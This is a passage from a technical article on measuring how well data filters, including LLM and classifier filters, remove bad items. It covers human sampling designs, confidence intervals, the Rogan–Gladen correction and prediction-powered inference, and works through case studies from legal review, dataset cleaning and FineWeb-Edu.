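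A court appointed Philip Favro to settle arguments over documents in a patent dispute between Deal Genius and O2COOL. As Favro recounts in *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* (2023), Deal Genius handed over 54 documents after a round of keyword searches. It then read 2,397 documents from the null set, the documents the searches had not returned, and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. The null set had grown to 662,502 documents, so Favro estimated that about 530 relevant ones remained. If all 54 were relevant, the searches had found about 9% of the relevant documents. This estimate is rough because it rests on the two relevant documents found in the sample.

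A further keyword search of the null set turned up 28 relevant documents, none of them in the sample. The sample contained only about 0.4% of the null set, so it had roughly a 90% chance of including none of the 28, though Favro thought the result cast doubt on the elusion test. A random sample is good for estimating how many documents are missing, even if a targeted search is better for finding them.

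Dataset builders can use both methods. Grossman and Cormack recommend searching the excluded documents for varied examples of what the review might have missed, since a review with good recall can still overlook an important category. For a filter, builders might search the kept text for phrases typical of cookie notices. But they can't take *m* from these searches, because the documents found are not a random sample.

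A builder who samples only the kept items, by contrast, has to assume that every removal was right, which makes recall look too high. The first section's example filter removed 58,500 documents and left 1,000 bad ones behind. If all 58,500 had been bad, recall would be 98%, but 49,500 of them were good, so recall was 90%.

Legal reviewers have overestimated recall by similar or larger margins. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, a post by an executive at a document-review company, describes a 2024 comparison by O'Halloran, Grossman and others. In one instance, an elusion sample alone gave a recall of 94%, while sampling every group of documents gave 65%. The executive has advised plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter checks on defendants, but judges have reached similar conclusions. In April 2025, the judge in an insulin-pricing case rejected a defendant's plan to rely on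 an elusion sample and ordered the defendant to sample the whole collection.

### Drawing and combining the samples

Grossman and Cormack's protocol samples all three groups a document could end up in: 400 documents that reviewers marked relevant, 400 that they rejected, and 1,600 that software excluded before anyone read them. The last sample is larger because relevant documents should be rare in that group. An expert then labels all 2,400 in random order, without knowing which group each came from.

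Mixing removed and kept documents matters as much as hiding the filter's verdicts, because annotators who receive all of one group and then all of the other may soon guess which is which.

To combine the groups, the builder weights each labelled item by the number of items it represents, which is the size of its group divided by the number sampled from it. If a filter removes 40,000 documents and keeps 960,000, and annotators label 400 from each group, each removed document in the sample represents 100 documents and each kept one represents 2,400. One bad document in the kept sample therefore adds as much to the estimate of bad documents missed as 24 in the removed sample add to the estimate of those caught.

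Weighting gives the same answer as the formulas and also works with more than two groups. For example, a builder might sample extra items that scored just above the cut-off, where mistakes are likely, and give each a smaller weight. A simple random sample of the whole dataset needs no weights, but it may include too few removed items to estimate precision. If the filter removes 1% of items, a random sample of 1,000 will include only about ten removed items.

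Filters with several steps need particular care because each step can miss some of what the previous one caught. Grossman and Cormack point out that if keyword searches, software and human reviewers each have a recall of 85%, the whole process has a recall of only 61% (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85). The biothreat filter in *Deep Ignorance* has a similar structure, because its classifier checks only documents that contain enough suspicious terms. If the list of terms caught 85% of harmful documents and the classifier removed 85% of those, overall recall would be 72%, but a builder who sampled only the documents that reached the classifier would measure 85%. The kept sample should therefore be drawn from the whole final dataset, including documents that never reached the classifier.

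Reviewers at the law firm Redgrave got two conflicting estimates of recall in 2026, according to ACEDS. They estimated 100% from an elusion sample, which is drawn from the documents that the software discarded, but 64% from an expert's blind review of a random sample of the whole collection. The software had passed relevant documents to human reviewers, who wrongly rejected them. The elusion sample could not include those documents because it covered only the software's discards.

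### Multi-News+: checking an unusual group of removals

Choi and colleagues removed 27,052 news articles, or 17.7% of their collection, using the now very old GPT-3.5. In 379 sets, the model classified every article as irrelevant to the summary, and three volunteers checked these decisions. Choi and colleagues counted a decision as wrong if any volunteer objected. By this strict rule, the model was right about 356 sets, or 93.9%.

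This figure resembles removal precision, but it describes whole sets, and those sets were unusual. Some were probably easy to judge, such as one in which the crawler had collected the same useless text five times. Others may have been harder than average, because a summary normally has a source, so finding none could mean that the model had misread the articles. The volunteers also saw the model's reasons for each decision, which may have made them more likely to agree.

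Even if 93.9% were the precision for all 27,052 removals, recall would depend on how many of the kept articles were bad.

| Bad share of kept articles, *m* | Removal recall | Wrongful-removal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 95% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 80% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 67% | 1.4% |

The check on the 379 sets is compatible with every row. Choi and colleagues' other check, on 153 articles, is more useful for estimating recall. They drew 60 sets at random from the validation data and judged every article in them, whether the filter had removed or kept it. The filter removed 17% of these articles, close to its overall rate, so the results need no reweighting. None of the 127 kept articles was bad.

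Even with no bad articles among the 127 checked, a residual error rate of about 2.3% is plausible, and recall would then be about 90%. The uncertainty is somewhat greater still, because articles from the same set are not independent. Even so, this small check is far better evidence of high recall than the 93.9% figure.

The errors in this dataset also seem to have been fairly easy to find. Of the 24 articles that the filter rightly removed in the random sample, 17 were system messages, such as a notice about where a comment would appear. The two articles it wrongly removed were harder to judge. One supported only the end of its summary, and the other gave background but was not directly connected to its summary.

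Choi and colleagues also trained two summarising models, BART and T5, on the original and cleaned collections. Cleaning improved the results slightly. BART's score on ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with the human one, rose from 48.64 to 49.17. However, the researchers tested all the models on the cleaned test set, whose inputs resembled the cleaned training data and lacked the clutter that the other models had learned to handle.

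This test could also hide wrongful removals. If GPT-3.5 had deleted a useful article from the test set, no model could have scored better by using it. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the original collection may suit a system that must summarise uncleaned web pages. Also testing the models on the original test set would have shown whether cleaning helped or hurt in that situation.

### RARE: equal samples from unequal groups

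Cho and Lee sampled both removed and kept items. Their pipeline for building benchmark questions first discards unsuitable facts extracted from documents, then discards flawed questions written from the remaining facts. For each stage, they took 120 removed items and 120 kept ones, and eight researchers judged 60 items each. The fact-filtering results were:

| Human verdict | Filter removes | Filter keeps |
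|---|---|---|
| Bad | 69 | 8 |
| Good | 51 | 112 |
| Total | 120 | 120 |

Removal precision is 69 ÷ 120, or 57.5%, and the residual error rate is 8 ÷ 120, or 6.7%. Neither needs correction, because each comes from a single group. Cho and Lee also report a recall of 89.6%, which is 69 ÷ 77. That figure would be correct only if the filter removed half of all the facts. With the same precision and residual error rate, recall would be very different at other removal rates.

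| Removal rate | Removal recall | Wrongful-removal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 31% |
| 43% | 87% | 26% |
| 20% | 68% | 10% |
| 5% | 31% | 2% |

The filter actually removed about 43% of the facts. Cho and Lee's appendix shows that 55.6% of facts from financial reports, 57.5% from patents and 58.0% from legal codes passed. At that removal rate, recall was about 87%, which is close to the published figure because the filter happened to remove nearly half of the facts. The filter also discarded about a quarter of the good facts.

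These estimates don't apply to the Wikipedia text, where the same filter removed only 27% of the facts and the human check included none of them. Entering 27% in the formula gives a recall of 76%, but that figure is right only if precision and the residual error rate were the same on Wikipedia. This is unlikely, since Cho and Lee describe the Wikipedia text as cleaner.

Question filtering had a precision of 50.8%, a residual error rate of 10% and a published recall of 83.6%. The appendix gives no removal rate for individual questions, but we can work out a lower limit from the share of attempts that succeeded. The pipeline wrote ten versions of each question and counted the attempt as successful if at least one version passed every check. 50.4% of attempts succeeded. The filter removed all ten versions in each failed attempt and may have removed some in successful ones, so it must have removed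 at least about half of the questions.

If the sampled questions were typical, recall was therefore at least about 84%. A higher removal rate would raise this estimate, but would also mean the filter had discarded more good questions. At a removal rate of 80%, recall would be 95%, but the filter would have removed 69% of the good questions, compared with 35% at a removal rate of 50%.

### A literature review: one missed record that represents ten

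In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, Mughal and Bilal (2026) used an LLM to filter papers for a review of studies in which LLMs create or act as test oracles. A test oracle determines whether a program's output is correct. Their database searches returned 2,245 records, excluding duplicates. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, screened the titles and abstracts, with instructions to keep uncertain cases. It kept 178 records and removed 2,067 (92%).

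Two authors then checked 385 records without seeing the model's decisions or each other's. They read all 178 kept records and 207 removed ones, chosen at random to cover about 10% of each group that the model had excluded for the same reason. Here a "good" record is one that they agreed was relevant.

| Human verdict | Filter removes (207 of 2,067 checked) | Filter keeps (all 178 checked) |
|---|---|---|
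| Bad (irrelevant) | 206 | 64 |
| Good (relevant) | 1 | 114 |

Mughal and Bilal report a recall of 99.1%, because the filter kept 114 of the 115 relevant records in the check. They treat relevant records as positive, so this means a wrongful-removal rate of 0.9%. But the table includes every kept record and only about one in ten removed records, so the one relevant record in the removed sample implies about ten such losses in total.

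| Measure | Unweighted | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant records that the filter kept | 99.1% | 92% |
| Wrongful-removal rate | 0.9% | 8% |
| Removal recall | 76% | 97% |

The researchers checked a much larger share of the records that the model had marked as relevant than of those it had marked as irrelevant. As with the cancer scan, the unweighted figures therefore made the filter look better at keeping relevant records than it was, and worse at removing irrelevant ones.

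Mughal and Bilal state that the 99.1% recall applies to the records they checked. They project that the filter lost about nine additional relevant records among the 1,860 exclusions that nobody read, with a plausible range of roughly 0 to 50. That range would mean the filter kept between 69% and 99% of all relevant records, so the published recall is at the optimistic end.

Only some of the relevant records lost at this stage would have ended up in the review. Mughal and Bilal read the full texts of 114 papers that had passed the human check and included 54. If the ten or so lost records had the same chance of inclusion, the filter removed about five studies that the review would have included. The real number could be lower, since the one known miss was a borderline case that they accepted only after discussing its full text. They have already read every record the filter kept, so they could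 make the estimate more precise only by reading more of the 1,860 excluded records they haven't read.

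## How many items to check, and how to correct the estimates

Mughal and Bilal's range of 0 to 50 lost records came from a single mistake in a sample of 207. Most checks on filters find similarly few mistakes, so a builder needs to know how uncertain the estimate is and how many more items people would have to read to make it more precise. The filter's decisions on the rest of the dataset can sometimes replace part of that reading, though they help least when bad items are rare.

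### Confidence intervals for a proportion

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would include the true value in 95% of repeated samples. For *k* bad items in a sample of *n*, the usual textbook formula is:

*k*/*n* ± 1.96 × √((*k*/*n*)(1 − *k*/*n*) ÷ *n*)

If people read 400 removed items and judge 320 of them bad, removal precision is 80%, give or take 4 points. The formula works well in this case but fails when errors are rare. For one error in 207 items, it gives a range from −0.5% to 1.4%. For no errors, it gives a range of zero width, which wrongly implies that the whole dataset is certain to be free of errors.

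The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It includes every true rate for which the observed count would lie within 1.96 standard errors of the expected count, and it calculates the standard error from that true rate instead of from the sample. With *z* = 1.96, its limits are:

(*k* + *z*²/2) ÷ (*n* + *z*²) ± *z* ÷ (*n* + *z*²) × √(*k*(*n* − *k*) ÷ *n* + *z*²/4)

The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval uses binomial probabilities directly. It excludes a true rate only if that rate would produce a count at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, less than 2.5% of the time. For one error in 207, the Wilson interval runs from 0.1% to 2.7% and the exact one from 0.01% to 2.7%. Applying 2.7% to the 1,860 records that nobody read gives the upper limit of 50 errors. Cho and Lee found eight bad facts among 120 kept ones, a residual error rate of 6.7%, for which both methods give an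 interval of about 3% to 13%. Exact intervals tend to be slightly wider than necessary, which suits a builder who has to guarantee a limit.

Both methods assume that each item is an independent draw. If 50 sampled pages come from the same website and share the same cookie notice, the builder learns little more from them than from one page. One solution is to resample whole groups. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether remarks by different reviewers of a paper were similar. It calculated its intervals by drawing 82 papers at random, with repeats, 10,000 times, including all of a paper's pairs of remarks each time that paper was drawn. A dataset builder could resample websites in the same way.

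### Samples with no errors

If a share *m* of the items is bad, a random sample of *n* items contains no bad ones with probability (1 − *m*)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when *m* is about 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A builder who finds no bad items in the sample can therefore be 95% confident that the share of bad items is below 3 ÷ *n*, which is known as the rule of three.

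A recent audit of a chemical dataset shows how much uncertainty can remain when a checked sample contains no errors. *Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs* (bin Javaid, Ben Hicham and colleagues, 2026) used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to extract records of experiments on recycling PET plastic from published papers. A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, compared each record with its paper and accepted or rejected it. The paper tested this judge on 296 records from papers whose experiments people had already catalogued by hand. A program also graded these records by matching them against the catalogue, and people then checked 112 of them.

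| Automatic verdicts | Records | Checked by people | Judge and people agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both graders accepted | 233 | 49 | 49 |
| Graders disagreed | 51 | 51 | 43 |
| Both graders flagged | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Total | 296 | 112 | 96 |

(The 233 and the 4 follow from the published figures by subtraction.)

Of the 233 records that both graders accepted, 49 were read and none of those was wrong. By the rule of three, the error rate among such records could still be as high as about 6%. The limit is slightly lower here because the group is small. If 13 or more of the 233 records had been wrong, a random 49 would have included at least one of them more than 95% of the time. So up to 12 of the 184 unread records could be wrong, and the judge would have missed all of them. By comparison, only four of the 12 records that both graders flagged were wrong.

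The published agreement rate of 85.7% (96 of 112) needs reweighting because people read every record that either grader flagged but only about a fifth of those that both accepted. After reweighting, the judge's estimated agreement with people is 95% across the 296 records, or 91% if the judge was wrong about 12 of the unread ones.

After this test, the judge accepted 2,661 of the 3,942 records in the full dataset. The 6% limit doesn't apply to these records because only the judge checked them. The matching program needs a hand-made catalogue, which the full dataset lacks. The test also covered only one type of reaction with one class of catalyst.

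The rule of three gives a one-sided limit. A two-sided 95% interval splits its 5% risk of error equally between the two ends, so software that reports one would give an upper limit of 7.3% for the same 49 records.

### Sample sizes for a 1% or 0.1% limit

A builder can also use the rule to choose a sample size. The table shows how many kept items people have to read to be 95% confident that the residual error rate is below a given limit, depending on how many bad items they find.

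| Bad items found | Sample needed for a 1% limit | Sample needed for a 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 |
| 3 | 773 | 7,752 |

The number of items to check is the same for a million documents as for a trillion. Dataset size matters only when the sample is a large part of the dataset, as with the chemical records.

Checking only the smallest sample often wastes effort, because a dataset that meets the limit can easily fail. If the true residual error rate is 0.5%, well within a 1% limit, 299 items will contain no bad ones only 22% of the time. The builder should choose the row before starting the check. Someone who finds one error in 299 items and then reads on to 473 has had two chances to pass, so the real confidence is lower than 95%.

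Estimating recall takes far more reading. In the million-document example, about 0.1% of the kept documents are bad, so a sample of 1,000 kept documents would contain about one bad one. The exact interval for one in 1,000 runs from 0.003% to 0.56%. Recall could then be anywhere from 63% to nearly 100%, even if removal precision were known perfectly. If the sample had 10,000 kept documents and 11 were bad, the range would narrow to between 83% and 95%.

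### The Rogan–Gladen correction

People can read only a few thousand documents, but the filter labels the whole dataset. The share it flags is a poor estimate of the share that is bad, because it includes good documents flagged by mistake and leaves out bad ones the filter missed. Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this in 1978, for medical screening tests.

Let *θ* be the base rate, *p* the share of items the filter flags, *q*₁ its recall and *q*₀ its specificity, which is one minus the wrongful-removal rate. The filter flags a share *q*₁ of the bad items and a share 1 − *q*₀ of the good ones, so:

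*p* = *q*₁*θ* + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − *θ*)

Collecting the terms in *θ* gives *p* − (1 − *q*₀) = *θ*(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1), and therefore:

*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) ÷ (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

In the million-document example, the filter flags 5.85% of documents and has a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The formula gives (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.0085 ÷ 0.85, or 1%, which matches the true rate.

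If the builder had measured specificity as 0.94, the numerator would be 0.0585 − 0.06, and the estimated share of bad documents would be −0.18%. With a specificity of 0.96, the estimate would be 2.2%. Most of the flagged documents are false alarms, so a small error in the false-alarm rate greatly changes the estimated share of bad documents. Measuring specificity on 1,000 good documents leaves an uncertainty of about ±1.4 percentage points, so either result could occur.

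A corrected estimate is negative when the filter flags fewer items than its measured false-alarm rate alone would produce. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* sets negative estimates to zero, which happens whenever GPT-5.4 calls less than 3.2% of pairs similar. That threshold is based on about three false alarms among 94 pairs, and the Wilson interval for the true rate runs from 1% to 9%. A corrected estimate of zero is therefore weak evidence that no pairs are similar.

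The correction also fails if the filter flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with automated transaction agents in which an LLM judge reported no defects and human reviewers confirmed 23. When *p* is zero, the formula can't give an estimate above zero, whatever the judge's recall.

The formula's denominator, *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, is Youden's *J*, a measure of how well the filter separates bad items from good ones. Dividing by a small *J* magnifies every error in the numerator. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that *J* is zero when a test flags true cases and non-cases at the same rate, which leaves the formula undefined.

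If people have labelled random samples of removed and kept items from the same dataset, the reweighting formula already gives the base rate, and Rogan–Gladen adds nothing. Rogan–Gladen is useful when the builder runs the same filter on new data. Suppose the filter flags 10% of next month's crawl. Using the earlier recall of 0.90 and specificity of 0.95, the estimated base rate is 0.05 ÷ 0.85, or 5.9%. Estimated removal precision rises from 15% to 53%, and the residual error rate from 0.1% to 0.65%. These estimates require no new labels, but they all depend on the filter's recall and specificity staying the same.

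### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is simpler. It takes the share of the whole dataset that the filter flags and subtracts the filter's average error in a random, human-labelled sample. Suppose people label 2,000 of the million documents and find 20 bad ones, while the filter flags 117 of the same 2,000. The filter has flagged 97 too many, or 4.85% of the sample. Subtracting this from the 5.85% flagged in the whole dataset gives an estimate of 1%.

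A refinement, PPI++, lets the builder decide how much weight to give the model:

estimate = bad share in the human sample + *λ* × (flagged share in the dataset − flagged share in the human sample)

If a larger share of documents is flagged in the sample than in the full dataset, the sample probably contains too many bad documents as well, and the second term lowers the estimate. Setting *λ* to 1 gives plain PPI, and setting it to 0 leaves out the model's labels. The best value depends on how closely the model's labels follow the human ones.

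Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that plain PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples unless the model is perfect, and that PPI++ with the best weight is at least as precise as either. In their simulations with a weak judge, whose recall and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals. On real votes between pairs of chatbots, with 40 to 50 human labels per comparison, PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide. Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, which makes them of almost no use for estimating a win rate.

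The table applies their formulas to a filter with a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. It gives the number of human labels each method would need to match the precision of 100 human labels used without the model, assuming a random human sample and a very large dataset.

| Base rate | Human labels alone | PPI++ | PPI | Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 87 | 486 | 670 |
| 10% | 100 | 44 | 60 | 80 |
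| 30% | 100 | 28 | 31 | 40 |

When 30% of items are bad, all three methods save most of the human labelling. When 1% are bad, plain PPI and Rogan–Gladen are several times worse than ignoring the filter. The filter then raises more than five false alarms for every bad document it catches, so its verdicts add more noise than information. PPI++ reduces this noise by giving the filter a weight of only 0.15, but it saves just 13 labels in 100.

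Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about Rogan–Gladen in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, although they recommend the method. When recall and specificity are both 90%, the method beats human labels alone only if the base rate is between 17% and 83%. When both are 99%, that range widens to between about 1% and 99%, and when both are below about 85%, the method never beats human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot comparisons was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

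They favor Rogan–Gladen because it still works when the human labels come from a set with a different base rate. Builders often label such sets because a random sample of a clean collection contains few bad items. Suppose people label a test set in which half the documents are bad. The filter flags 47.5% of it, which is 2.5 points too few, so PPI adds 2.5 points to the 5.85% and estimates that 8.35% of the million documents are bad. Rogan–Gladen uses only the recall and specificity from the test set and still returns 1%.

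A builder who can have people label a random sample of the dataset should prefer PPI++, which doesn't require the filter's error rates to be constant. A builder whose labels come from elsewhere can use Rogan–Gladen, but has to assume that the filter's recall and specificity are the same in this dataset.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly that assumption can fail. Fiedler used other LLMs as judges to compare how accurately two models answered exam-style questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. On biology questions, one judge had a *J* of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. Applying one model's error rates to both could give a confident result in favour of the less accurate model. Fiedler recommends measuring *J* separately for each model before sharing error rates between them. For a filter, this would mean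 labelling some of the new data first, which removes part of the saving.

### When errors cluster

A filter's overall recall and specificity depend on the mix of documents it is tested on. Suppose 10% of the million documents are medical discussions, and the filter wrongly removes 23% of the good medical discussions but only 3% of the other good documents. Its average wrongful-removal rate is still 5%. Suppose the next crawl contains twice the share of medical discussions, while 1% of documents in every group are bad, as before. The average rises to 7%, and the filter flags 7.8% of the crawl. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with the old specificity gives a base rate of 3.3%, more than three times the true 1%. Testing the filter again on the old labelled documents wouldn't reveal the problem, because the filter itself hasn't changed.

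Pinterest faces this difficulty when it estimates what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe a system that samples content every day, has an LLM label it and weights the results by views. They calculate that if 0.1% of views go to violations and the LLM wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of what it flags doesn't break the rules, although the wrongly flagged content usually comes close to breaking them.

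A mistake about a widely seen image affects Pinterest's estimate more than one about a rarely seen image. If popular or high-risk content is also harder to judge, error rates from a convenient test set will be wrong for this estimate, and so will any correction that uses them. Dobi and colleagues therefore send a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers and weight the reviewers' findings the same way as the LLM's. A builder who wants to estimate the share of training text that is bad, rather than the share of documents, would similarly need to weight errors by document length.

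Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure. Dobi and colleagues suggest applying Rogan–Gladen once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share. The filter in the million-document example is far above that threshold, with a false-alarm rate of 5% and a measured share of 5.85%. Dobi and colleagues also recommend using most of the validation budget to check good items when violations are rare, because most of the uncertainty then comes from the false-alarm rate.

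Another remedy is to estimate separate error rates for different kinds of item. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) does this with maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the observed counts most probable. The method estimates the base rate, recall and false-alarm rate together, from a small set with both human and model labels and a large set with only model labels. It also limits recall and the false-alarm rate to ranges that are plausible given the human labels, so that a few unusual labels can't produce absurd estimates.

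The stratified version sorts items into equal-sized groups by the judge's confidence, estimates the three values within each group, then averages the base rates across groups. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the unstratified method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other unstratified methods. Stratifying reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative, and the gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

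The ranges can introduce their own bias if they exclude the true error rates. Shen and colleagues show that when failures are rare, a wrong range for the false-alarm rate does the most harm. Grouping by confidence helps only if the judge's confidence is lower on the items it gets wrong. If the filter in the example had the same confidence on medical discussions as on everything else, the groups would mix medical discussions with other documents, and the builder would do better to group documents by subject.

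### Dividing a fixed budget

With a fixed number of human labels, the best division depends on what the builder wants to estimate. Statisticians use a rule called Neyman allocation: the number of labels for each group should be proportional to the group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of the labels within it. A group in which every item is good needs few labels, and a group with an even mixture needs many. For 2,000 labels in the million-document example, the rule and its equivalent for recall give roughly these divisions:

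| Quantity to estimate | Removed documents to check | Kept documents to check |
|---|---|---|
| Removal precision | 2,000 | 0 |
| Base rate | 800 | 1,200 |
| Removal recall | 140 | 1,860 |

With this division, 27 labels estimate the base rate as well as 100 from a simple random sample. An even split needs 28, and PPI++, which corrects the estimate afterwards, needed 87. Sampling the removed documents more heavily therefore helps much more than the correction, because a random sample of 2,000 documents would include only about 117 removed ones.

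Estimating recall requires the opposite emphasis, because the builder has plenty of evidence about the 9,000 bad documents the filter caught but almost none about the 1,000 it missed.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) gives a formula for the total number of labels needed when the model's ratings predict human ones with a squared correlation of *R*². The human sample can't shrink below 1 − *R*² of its original size, however many items the model rates. With an *R*² of 0.7 and 2,000 model ratings, 65 human ratings give an estimate as precise as 200 human ratings would alone. PPI++ reduces the number of human ratings needed so little in the million-document example because *R*² there is 0.13.

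Kim also considers two groups of items of equal size, one where *R*² is 0.8 and one where it is 0.3. The best division takes 33 human ratings from the first group and 61 from the second, 94 in total. A poor division takes 150 and 45, or 195 in total, for the same precision. Sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101. The best division therefore saves only about seven ratings, while a bad guess about where the model is reliable adds about a hundred.

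Simple designs also work well in experiments on real data. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) hid the human labels in four existing datasets and tested how well different methods recovered the overall averages from a sample. Sorting items into ten groups by the model's score and sampling each group in proportion to its size gave most of the benefit. Adding a PPI-type correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%.

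Unequal sampling sometimes helped more than proportional sampling, but it increased the error when the model was confident about items on which human labels varied. Using an initial batch of human labels to decide how to divide the sample improved the results for 17 of 19 question-answering systems, but in only one of eight tests on human preferences. Even for the question-answering systems, the ordinary 95% intervals included the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling within score groups. Their datasets mostly concern common outcomes, such as which of two answers people prefer, so a builder looking for rare bad items has more reason to sample unequally.

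Pinterest favours content with high risk scores when it samples, which made violations 6 to 11 times as common as in samples drawn by views alone. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, a moderate preference for high scores made the interval 46% narrower, but an extreme preference made it almost three times as wide as the moderate one did. Under the extreme preference, the sample contained few low-scoring items, and each represented so many others that a single label could change the estimate substantially.

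The same danger arises when a builder stops checking items that look safe. Bin Javaid and colleagues conclude from the chemical audit that people should review only the records on which the automatic graders disagree. This may be an efficient way to find errors to fix, but it provides no information about the errors that both graders miss. Neyman allocation can lead to the same mistake if the builder estimates the standard deviations from a small first batch. The 49 accepted records contained no errors, so their standard deviation was zero, and the rule would assign no more labels to a group in which 12 records could still be wrong. A builder can prevent this by setting a minimum number of labels for every group in advance. For kept items, that minimum should be at least 299 if a residual error rate of 1% would matter.

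## Small classifiers trained on a language model's labels

Most of the checks above tested LLMs that judged every item. In web-scale collections, a small classifier trained on an LLM's labels judges nearly all the items, and its builders usually test it against that LLM instead of against people.

### Why builders train a student

*GPT-4o as the Gold Standard* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) estimated that filtering OpenWebText, a collection of 9 billion tokens, with GPT-4o would cost about $67,000. At that rate, filtering the 15 trillion tokens behind FineWeb-Edu would have cost about $110 million. *The FineWeb Datasets* reports that a small classifier scored them in 6,000 hours of computing on H100 chips, which would cost $30,000 even at $5 an hour. *TBDFILTERING* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) still called it infeasible to run an LLM on every document.

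The builder trains the student on the teacher's labels for a sample, chooses a cut-off using some labels held back from training, and then runs the student on the whole dataset. FineWeb-Edu used a very simple student. An existing model turned each page into a list of numbers representing its content, and the student scored the page by multiplying each number by a learned weight and adding up the results.

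### What FineWeb-Edu's 82% measured

FineWeb-Edu's developers tested the student on 50,000 held-out labels from its teacher, Llama 3 70B, and reported an F1 score of 82% at the cut-off of 3. They treated the teacher's labels as the truth, so the score measures agreement with Llama 3. The student's agreement with human judgement could be higher or lower.

Even as a measure of agreement, 82% is flattering. The classifier's model card, copied in *Text Classification*, compares the two models' scores on 46,867 pages. Applying the cut-off to both sets of scores gives this table:

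| Teacher's verdict | Student removes | Student keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | 41,694 | 834 | 42,528 |
| Keep | 1,660 | 2,679 | 4,339 |
| Total | 43,354 | 3,513 | 46,867 |

The student's F1 is 97% for removed pages and 68% for kept ones. These average 83%, so the published figure is probably an average of this kind. The student removed 38% of the pages the teacher would have kept, and 24% of the pages the student kept fell below the teacher's cut-off.

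Most of these disagreements were about borderline pages. The student removed 1,660 pages that the teacher would have kept, and 1,473 of them had a 3 from the teacher and a 2 from the student. The student removed only 13% of the pages that the teacher scored 4 or 5. It also gave fewer high scores (three pages got a 5, compared with 125 from the teacher), so the same cut-off kept 19% fewer pages with the student's scores than with the teacher's.

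### How the errors compound

Suppose 80% of a student's removals match the teacher's, and people endorse 80% of those matching removals. It is tempting to multiply the two and conclude that the student's removal precision is 64%. But people may also endorse some of the removals that the teacher would not have made. If *x* is the share of those that they endorse, then:

*P* = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2*x* = 0.64 + 0.2*x*

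Precision can therefore lie anywhere from 64% to 84%, and no comparison with the teacher can narrow the range.

One reason to expect *x* to be above zero is that a student learns from thousands of labels, so the teacher's occasional mistakes tend to cancel out and the student may be right where the teacher was wrong. In the JQL project, the students slightly outperformed their teachers against human labels. However, a student also learns its teacher's consistent mistakes.

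The 80% rate of human endorsement also has to be measured on removals where the student and teacher agree. These are probably easier cases than the teacher's removals as a whole, so a builder can't simply reuse a precision figure from an earlier check of the teacher.

Methods designed to limit errors can have the same weakness. *CascadeFilter* (2026) chooses two thresholds for a three-stage filter to reduce its cost while limiting its error relative to an "oracle", the reference whose answers count as correct. If the oracle is an LLM, the filter could stay within the limit while repeating every mistake the LLM makes.

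### SIEVE: choosing which items the teacher labels

Zhang and colleagues' system, SIEVE, reduced the number of labels needed from GPT-4o. If only a few snippets in a hundred are about climate change, most labels in a random sample go to irrelevant text. SIEVE instead used active learning, which means choosing items to label that are still difficult for the student to classify. After each batch of labels, the system retrained the student and estimated the score that best separated GPT-4o's positive labels from its negative ones. It then sent GPT-4o more snippets with scores near that point. Random sampling needed roughly three to six times as many labels to train an equally good student.

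Five filters were tested on OpenWebText. The agreement figures below are balanced accuracy, which is the average of the student's accuracy on snippets GPT-4o passed and its accuracy on snippets GPT-4o failed.

| Filter | Labels from GPT-4o | Total cost | Student's agreement with GPT-4o | GPT-4o's agreement with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential elections | 60,000 | $470 | 95.6% | 95.6% |
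| Climate | 7,500 | $120 | 96.7% | 96.6% |
| Artificial intelligence | 6,000 | $110 | 95.7% | 95.5% |
| Mainstream knowledge | 100,000 | $800 | 91.0% | 92.4% |
| Text quality | 60,000 | $470 | 86.3% | 88.2% |

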